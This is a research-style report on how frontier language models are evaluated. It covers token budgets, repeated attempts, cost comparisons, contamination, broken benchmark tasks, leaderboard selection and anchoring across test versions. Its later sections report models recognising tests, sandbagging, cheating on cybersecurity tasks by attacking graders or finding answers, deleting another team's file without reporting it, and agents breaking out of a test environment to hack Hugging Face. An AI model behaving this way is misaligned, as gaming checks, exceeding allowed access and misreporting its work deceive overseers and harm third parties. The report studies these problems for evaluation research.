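The broadest test of these ideas is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study that ran six models, three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, on five benchmarks. These were Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro, which test coding; FrontierMath, which contains expert-level mathematics problems; Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers expert knowledge in many subjects; and the hard part of HealthBench, which marks medical advice against criteria written by doctors.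 The study also included earlier UK AISI data from 71 short hacking tasks and The Last Ones. This brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only models in both groups could have results for all seven.

All the models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. When the history of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, so the run could continue past the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. The token cap per run was 5 to 30 million on the five main benchmarks, 50 million on the hacking tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones.

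A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half of the runs, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. In the other half, it showed only that the answer had been saved. A second AI model ended runs that kept producing the same answer. Each model made five runs per task under each condition, or nearly 24,000 runs across the five main benchmarks. The two cybersecurity tests used only the condition with feedback.

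### What larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues worked out the usual budget for each benchmark from published tests, then measured how much the average score rose between that budget and their own cap. They separately measured the gain from the first submission in a run to the best result after repeated submissions:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated submission (points) |
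|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 6.4 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 10.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap and can't be added together, since a model can submit several answers within the usual budget.

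The FrontierMath result is less reliable than it looks because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain amounts to between one and two problems. Those 12 are also public, and newer models may have been trained on them. The HLE result is more reliable because it used 100 questions, but the error range is almost as wide.

Whether the gains on the coding tests look tiny depends on what counts as the usual budget. Terminal-Bench limits runs by time, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task. The researchers converted these limits to about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain from 7.3 million. UK AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two coding tests by about 25%. Most of the benefit therefore comes before 7.3 million tokens, and a tester who stops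 at 1 million will miss it.

The claim that newer models gain more also holds only for some tests. Newer models' scores rose faster with extra tokens on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but there was little sign of this on the other three benchmarks the study checked. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. One likely reason is that a model can run its code or try an attack and correct its mistakes, but it can't check medical advice this way.

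All 12 models come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the newest dates from April 2026. A better scaffold might use the extra tokens better, so the small gains don't prove that a benchmark has reached its limit.

### What more attempts added

Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks under a generous scoring rule, which counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no way to identify the correct one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often produced a good answer and then made it worse.

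Feedback mattered most on HLE, where repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-bench Pro the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points, and on the other three benchmarks feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success. Feedback is realistic for programming, where a developer can run tests on the code. It is less realistic for expert questions, because a user who could tell the model whether its answer was right would have little need to ask.

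A tester can also divide the same number of tokens among several independent runs. With ten short runs instead of one long one, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 42% to 61% on HLE and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It rose by only 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro. The newest models gained least, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run.

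Some of the HealthBench gain may come from grading errors. The AI model that graded the answers often disagreed with stronger graders, marking some answers higher than they did and others lower. Taking the best of ten marks favours the ones that are too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of a best-of-ten score.

The number of attempts can even push a score in opposite directions, depending on what counts as success. If a model solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

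chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success in all k attempts = pᵏ

If a model has a 60% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts and a 1.7% chance of succeeding all eight times. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and a model may solve some of them every time, so the fall from 60% is usually less steep. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a drop from 60% to 25% on the customer service test tau-bench when an agent had to succeed in all eight attempts. The chance of at least one success suits a test of dangerous abilities, because an attacker may need only one. A company that wants to automate refunds needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed every time.

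### Equal tokens, money, time or attempts

To compare models fairly, a tester has to choose what to hold equal. Take two invented models whose scores rise with the number of tokens they may use on each task:

| Tokens per task | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 32% | 44% | 56% | 68% |

Model A costs $8 per million tokens, processes 4 million an hour and always finishes by 4 million. Model B costs $2 per million tokens, processes 2 million an hour and goes on to 8 million. The winner changes with the rule:

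| What is equal | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens: 2 million | 55% | 44% | A |
| Money: $8 | 50% (1 million tokens) | 56% (4 million tokens) | B |
| Time: 30 minutes | 55% (2 million tokens) | 32% (1 million tokens) | A |
| Attempts: one, with no other limit | 60% (4 million tokens, $32) | 68% (8 million tokens, $16) | B |

The size of the budget can change which model wins, just as the rule can. If both models get 8 million tokens instead of 2 million, B also wins under the equal-token rule.

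**Tokens** are easy to count and don't depend on prices, so they are useful for tracking progress over time. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models across a wide range of matched token budgets. But an equal token limit penalises models that write more for the same result. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. Testers also count tokens differently. Published limits for HLE cover only what the model writes, while UK AISI's caps also count everything it reads, which for an agent includes much of its own history again at every step.

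Buyers care about cost, which testers have to measure from the actual bill rather than the list price. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight models on nine tasks. In 21.8% of pairs, the model with the lower list price cost more in total, in one case 28 times as much. In a revised version with 12 tasks, the share was 32%. Much of the bill comes from reasoning that the user may never see. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost in runs where it was switched on.

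Reporting cost alongside score can change how a close result looks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that, on ten simulated robot tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.2% at about $18 per task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 98.8% at $12, and the older Opus 5 scored 91% at $60. Opus 5.5 ranks first on score alone, but few buyers would pay 50% more than the price of Sonnet 5.5 for another 0.4 percentage points.

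Giving every model the same budget in dollars is a poor way to compare ability, however, because a developer can improve its model's result by cutting the price. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) found that cost often separates models with tied scores, but mostly reflects the price per token and how much each model writes. A fixed budget also buys more every year. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a $10 cap would buy performance that cost about $130 a year earlier.

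**Time** matters when someone is waiting for the result, as when responding to a cyberattack. But the time a model takes depends on how fast the host runs it and how busy the service is. With an open-weight model, the tester can get a faster result by renting better hardware.

The number of attempts is the simplest thing to hold equal, but one attempt can use far more computing than another. Developers choose different default levels of reasoning effort. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 reasons at high effort unless the user chooses another level. A test that allows "one attempt at default settings" therefore lets each developer decide how much computing its model uses.

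A testing body wouldn't have to choose in advance between measuring budgets in tokens and measuring them in money. If it gives every model the same number of attempts and a high budget cap, and records tokens, dollars and time throughout each run, it can plot the same results against all three. It would still need to say which chart to use for which question. A government studying misuse should look at both the expensive end of the curve, where a well-funded attacker would operate, and the cheap end, which shows what almost anyone could do.

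### What a full curve costs

Testers can plot score against token budget from one set of runs at the highest budget. If they record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, a run capped at 50 million tokens also gives the result at 1, 5 and 10 million. This assumes the model would have worked the same way under a lower cap, which may not be true if the scaffold tells it how many tokens it has left. Each level of reasoning effort needs separate runs.

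The whole curve therefore costs roughly as much as its most expensive point. At a cap of 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model, or $35,500 for ten models. Raising the cap to 100 million would at most double the cost, since many runs finish early.

Irregular suggests deciding where to set the cap by calculating the cost per success, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. In an invented example, attempts that cost $1 and succeed 5% of the time give a cost of $20 per success. With a higher cap, attempts might cost $5 and succeed 50% of the time, or $10 per success. With an even higher cap, they might cost $12 and succeed 60% of the time, or $20 per success again. The middle cap is the most economical, but it doesn't show the most a model can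 do. To measure that, UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra tokens no longer enable a model to complete new tasks.

Many agent benchmarks cost more than UK AISI's hacking tasks. Hugging Face collected these prices in April 2026 for one evaluation of one model or agent:

| Benchmark | Work involved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software faults | $4–$1,600 |
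| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5–$1,610 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | $8–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

The wide ranges come from differences in the model, scaffold and token budget. Spending more doesn't guarantee a better score. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, and another scored 42% for $171. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), an academic project that tracks these costs, found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of its comparisons.

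### Who can afford repeated runs

HAL spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks, running each combination once. Hugging Face estimates that running each combination eight times would cost about $320,000. Testing six models on PaperBench three times each would cost about $171,000. Frontier developers can easily afford these sums, and a well-funded government institute can afford them for selected tests, but most university groups can't. Even single runs can be expensive for a small team. One run of GAIA can cost more than a graduate student's travel budget for the year. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800, and *EarlyEval* (2026) reports more than $2,200 for one model on SWE-bench Multimodal.

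Falling prices are of limited help because testers want results for the newest models at the largest budgets. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* argues that expensive tests are worth running because the abilities they reveal soon become cheap. If prices keep falling at Roodman's rate, an attack that costs $60 to run today would cost less than $5 in a year.

Testers can save money by running fewer tasks, but this works less well for agents than for simple questions. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the cost of question-and-answer benchmarks 100- to 200-fold with almost no change in the ranking. For agents, keeping only tasks that 30–70% of past attempts solved cuts the cost 2- to 3.5-fold, but it would also remove the hardest tasks, which show what a larger budget adds. Sharing full records of each run is a safer way to save, because other testers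 could reuse them instead of paying to repeat the runs.

Testers often don't state the limits of a test, though doing so takes almost no effort. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources, including developers' announcements, model cards and leaderboards. They found that 42 gave no token limit, 57 gave no cost limit, and 34 did not say how many times the model attempted each task.

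## Test questions that leak, contain errors or are recognised by the model

Even when testers match the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts, a score can be a poor measure of the ability the test is meant to assess. The model may have seen the questions during training, or the answer key may be wrong. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or find a way to pass without doing the task. These problems can affect one model more than another, so they can change rankings as well as scores.

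### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality a test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for qualities that can't be observed directly, such as personality, and "reasoning" in an AI model can't be observed directly either. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, as an example. Its creators wanted to measure mathematical reasoning, so they used word problems and counted an answer as right only if it matched the key exactly. A model can reason soundly and still fail such a problem because it misreads the text or gets the arithmetic wrong, and it can pass because it remembers the problem.

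Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers that six leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and an AI filter cut these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Nearly all had a weakness somewhere:

- 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".
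- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took their questions entirely from datasets that happened to be easy to get.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

The mathematics contest AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's high score therefore doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers.

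The counts depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and frontier developers often advertise their scores on them.

One way to check a test's validity is to see whether its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. CAISI's two software engineering tests would do badly on the convergent check because they rank Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in opposite orders. At least one of them must measure something narrower than software engineering.

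### Questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which can include a benchmark's own files, forum posts about its questions and the exams the questions came from. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. New benchmarks can also be contaminated from the start if they reuse data from older ones, as 42.6% of the benchmarks in the review did.

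Coding benchmarks are especially likely to leak because their tasks often come from public software projects, whose correct fixes are also online. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and eighteen months later called it "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Suppose a model could solve a share p of the questions without help, and can recall the answers to a share r of all the questions, easy and hard alike. Its score is then

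S = p + r × (1 − p)

Contamination raises the scores of weaker models most, because they have more wrong answers to correct. Suppose two models would score 80% and 60% on questions they had never seen. If each can recall half the answers, they score 90% and 80%, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 10. If only the weaker model saw the questions, both score 80%.

The most direct way to detect leaked questions is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. Normally only the developer can do this, and the search misses paraphrased or translated questions. Benchmark authors can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files. Developers can then remove any document that contains the string from their training data, and a model that can reproduce it was almost certainly trained on the files. But people who copy a question to another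 website usually don't copy the string.

Outsiders can test for contamination by giving a model the first half of a question and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. An exact completion is strong evidence of contamination, but a failure is only weak evidence against it, because a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

Another method is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model scores lower on them. Bean and colleagues cite a study that did this for GSM8K and found significant drops. The method needs a lot of questions. With 200 old questions, 200 new ones and a score of about 70%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 4.6 percentage points, so chance alone could explain a drop of up to 9 points. The score might also drop because the new questions are harder.

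When developers spend years trying to raise their scores on a popular benchmark, they keep the training techniques that happen to work on it. Their scores can then rise faster than the underlying ability even if no question ever leaks, and none of the methods above detects this.

### Faulty tasks and exhausted benchmarks

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew that advice in July after an audit. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI concluded that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

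An automated filter first read the instructions, the models' attempts and the grading tests, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and examined the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers looked at each task. The agents' route found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Most of the faults were of four kinds, which push scores in different directions:

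| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand details that the instructions never mention, and reject working solutions | Too low |
| Underspecified instructions | The instructions leave out a requirement that the model could not reasonably infer | Too low |
| Misleading instructions | The instructions point to behaviour that the tests reject | Too low |
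| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so incomplete work passes | Too high |

The two routes disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither route re-examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of faults could be higher. OpenAI has an interest in the result, because buyers use this benchmark to compare its models with competitors' models. But OpenAI was withdrawing its own recommendation, and the engineers, who first judged each task without seeing the filter's analysis, found more faults than the agents did.

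The best models had already reached 80.3% on this benchmark, or about 587 tasks. The engineers found 249 tasks broken, which leaves only 482, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from tests that accept incomplete work. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or learned it from the published fix. A faulty test can therefore reward contamination, because a model that remembers the original code knows details that no one could work out from the instructions.

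A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to separate them. SWE-bench Pro came close to saturation in eight months, as its top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. By a standard statistical measure, the information a question gives about a model's ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. A question that a model solves 95% of the time (0.0475) therefore gives about a fifth as much information as one it solves half the time (0.25).

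Faulty questions also matter more as scores approach the maximum, because they account for a growing share of the remaining failures. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed to six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, when OpenAI examined the tasks that its models often failed. These tasks made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The slowdown was therefore weak evidence that AI coding had stopped improving.

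### Entering many versions and publishing the best

Even when no questions are leaked or faulty, a developer can raise its published score by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They combined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic groups had none.

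The leaderboard turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a method that sports rankings also use. On the scale familiar from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R is a model's rating. A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means about 52%.

Every rating includes some luck, and choosing the highest of several ratings favours the lucky ones. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It received 1,052 points under one name and 1,069 under the other, and four other models ranked between the two. The margins of error were about 21 points each, so the standard error was about 11. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of several identical entries will on average beat the model's true rating by this much:

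| Identical entries | Standard error of 11 points | Four times as many votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 8 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 12 points |

Singh and colleagues reported larger gains from a simulation in which the versions differed in quality: about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena, the leaderboard's operator, objected that these numbers depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the last figure in the table, and said the effect disappears as new votes come in. Arena also said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and allowed any provider to enter several versions. It promised to mark some ratings as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000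 new votes.

New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, as Arena says, but not the part that comes from choosing the version its voters like best. Arena regards that part as a real improvement in the model, but whether it is depends on what the leaderboard is supposed to measure, since a version can please voters without being better at anything else. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks. Arena answered that this test has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so it doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard itself.

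The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first reply didn't address the most important point, that developers could keep their weaker results private. The study has a conflict of interest, since many of its researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. But its main remedy, to publish every result with no right to withdraw it, doesn't depend on who is right about the size of the effect.

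### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its safety score will be too high. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, because their software detected test conditions. A safety score can also be too low, if the model behaves badly because it has worked out that the situation is a simulation and nobody can get hurt.

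In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from everyday work. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

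The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues describe a 2025 study, led by Joe Needham, that found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The two studies used different records, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 doesn't show how much models have improved.

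The models may be responding partly to features unrelated to testing, such as which model wrote a conversation. All of them judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to look more like real use than those written by other models, and differences between the writing models accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores on the real-use records. The test records also include many short questions and answers, and a model would be expected to recognise a multiple-choice science question as an exam. Such recognition does little harm in a science test, but much more in a test of whether a model will misuse access to a company's email.

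The figures also cover only what models can do when asked directly. How often they think about tests unprompted is harder to measure. In tests by Apollo Research in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned that it might be in a test in up to a third of the runs designed to check for scheming. Anthropic reported that stated suspicion of this kind rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied by examining their internal activity. The same paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion too often for the results to be reliable.

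A model that recognises a test could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it could solve 80% of a set of dangerous tasks but deliberately failed some and scored 50%, its score would be the same as that of a weaker model. A 2024 study led by Teun van der Weij showed that language models can sandbag when someone instructs or trains them to. *EvalDetectBench* doesn't measure how often frontier models do it unprompted. Sandbagging could also distort the benchmark's own results, because a model could hide its awareness by answering falsely when asked whether a record came from a test.

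Some researchers have changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering internal signals linked to awareness of being tested. This is better evidence than asking the model, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for closed models. Without that access, a tester can at least measure how recognisable each safety test is and publish the figure with the result.

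### Cheating on the task

An agent with tools can also get a passing score by breaking the rules. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five models on cybersecurity tasks in which the model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. UK AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task or broke its rules, such as by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software.

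Every model tried it in some runs. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. When UK AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve, the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

Asking the models afterwards is an unreliable way to check for cheating, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. UK AISI reads the records of runs by hand before it publishes capability results, which slows its work. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has raised its scores.

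Cheating can inflate a score considerably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports that 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark, but that 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. The average without them was

41.5% × (1 − 0.371) = 26.1%

Cheating raised some models' pass rates as much as fivefold. It can also reverse a ranking. For example, model A might pass 60% of tasks and model B 50%. If 40% of A's passes and 10% of B's came from cheating, removing them leaves A with 36% and B with 45%. These corrected figures may be too low, though, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. To find out, the tester has to close the loophole and run the task again.

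Earlier audits had found much less cheating. NIST found it in 0.3% of the records from Cybench, another cybersecurity benchmark, and a second study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The rate depends on the models, the tasks and how hard the auditor looks. The strictest instructions against cheating that Kouremetis tried cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

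In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

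These rates can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. A model that cheats in 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs hasn't necessarily cheated on 62.8% of the coding tasks it passed elsewhere, because Gray Swan's scenarios contain particular temptations to cheat and its count includes harmful shortcuts that wouldn't fool a grader. A low rate might partly reflect a model's ability to recognise such scenarios as tests. But the rates vary so widely that testers can't assume, without checking, that cheating affects all models equally.

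Models sometimes cheat by finding the answers during the test, which is a form of contamination. NIST describes cases in CAISI's own records in which some models found published solutions and others exploited the grader. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after it found that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) recounts the most serious case, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Testers therefore have to keep the answers where the model can't reach them, even by hacking.

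A tester can also plant shortcuts on purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to command-line tasks, designed so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This avoids relying on human reviewers or AI judges, who can both be wrong, but it only counts uses of the planted loopholes.

### Secret questions and regular replacement

In a held-out test, the tester keeps the questions secret from developers. The tester usually publishes a few sample questions and the scoring rules, runs the test itself and releases only the scores. It can also publish part of a benchmark and keep the rest secret. A model that does much better on the public part than on an equally difficult secret part was probably trained on the public questions.

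Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones. OpenAI was able to audit 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks because they were public. If a third of the tasks in a secret test were broken, outsiders would see only plausible scores. A testing body could let independent experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish questions once it stops using them. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test beforehand, so anyone could later confirm the released questions are the ones it used.

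The questions can also leak during the test itself. A closed model normally runs on servers that its developer controls, so the tester has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues note that providers who serve their own models on Chatbot Arena receive every question that users put to those models. The researchers raised their own share of the questions from 5.9% to 19.4% by entering three versions instead of one. A developer can benefit from the questions alone, because it can pay experts to write the answers. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the tester has no easy way to check. Testing on the tester's own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, would avoid this.

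Questions that have leaked or become too easy need replacing. Some testers write new ones on a fixed schedule, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for quarterly updates. Others use a program to generate questions, for instance by changing the numbers and conditions in a mathematics problem. This is cheap, but a model can learn the pattern behind the questions without having seen each one. Questions written by experts are harder to predict but cost far more, since each needs an author, someone to check it and often a working computing environment.

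Replacing questions also breaks comparisons over time. If one model scores 60% in January and another scores 60% on a new version in July, the second model could be better, worse or equally good, depending on how the difficulty changed.

### Linking old and new versions with anchor questions

School and professional exams deal with this by repeating some questions, called anchors, in both versions. Suppose each version of an AI test has 400 questions, 100 of which are anchors, and two models get these invented results:

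| | Model A on the January version | Model B on the July version |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 questions | 60% | 60% |
| The 100 anchors | 55% | 70% |

Both models scored 60% overall, but B did better on the questions that they had in common. The July version must therefore be harder. To estimate what B would have scored in January, the tester can convert the percentages to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a gap of ten points means more near 90% than near 50%. B's lead on the anchors is

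ln(0.70 / 0.30) − ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65

A's overall score of 60% is 0.41 in log-odds. Adding B's lead of 0.65 gives 1.05, so B would probably have scored about 74% on the January version.

With only one model on each version, the estimate is rough. The standard error of B's lead is about 0.30, so B's January score could be from about 62% to 84%. If many models take each version, the tester can use all their answers to work out how hard the new questions are compared with the anchors, and the error shrinks. The method assumes that the anchors cover the same mix of skills as the rest of the test. If most of them involve algebra, a model that has improved only in algebra will seem to have improved across the whole test.

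Anchors stay in use longer than other questions, so they have more time to leak, and a leak makes newer models look better than they are. If a few anchors suddenly become much easier than the others, the tester can drop them. But if all the anchors leak together, the change looks the same as real progress. A safer design uses different anchors each time, so that the first and second versions share one set and the second and third share another. However, each link between versions adds some error. If the links are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the error after nine links is three times the error of one.

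AI testers, unlike exam boards, can also give a new test to old models. Students learn between exams, but the files of an open-weight model stay the same, and a model whose training ended before the new questions existed can't have learned them in training. The tester could keep a few such models and run them on every new version of the test, with the same scaffold and budget each time. This works less well for closed models, which companies change or withdraw. The reference models also have to be reasonably strong, because testers learn little about how hard the new questions are from a model that gets almost all of them wrong.

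## What the FDA and the TGA do, and how far the comparison with AI holds

People who want stricter testing of AI often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI", as Carpenter and Ezell recount in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license the most capable systems. The FDA and its Australian counterpart, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), have long made companies produce evidence about risky products. But both agencies mostly judge tests that the companies carry out themselves, and neither works by running one test on all competing products.

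### How a new drug gets through the FDA

A company first studies a new drug in the laboratory and in animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. The application contains the results so far, the plans for the trials, and information about how the company makes the drug and who will run the studies. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research for patients, reviewers have 30 days to respond. They can delay or stop a trial if it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk or if the investigators aren't qualified, but they rarely do. The trials then go through three phases before the company can apply to sell the drug:

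| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and plan Phase 3 | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and look for rarer side effects | 25–30% |

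Multiplying the percentages shows that only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get past Phase 3.

The company runs these trials, often through contractors. The FDA "does not develop, manufacture or test drugs", according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about CDER* (CDER is its drug centre). It offers advice on trial design, which the company may ignore, but a company that does so risks working for years on a trial that won't convince the FDA's reviewers. The company and the FDA therefore usually agree beforehand on the endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the drug worked, such as survival or a fall in blood pressure.

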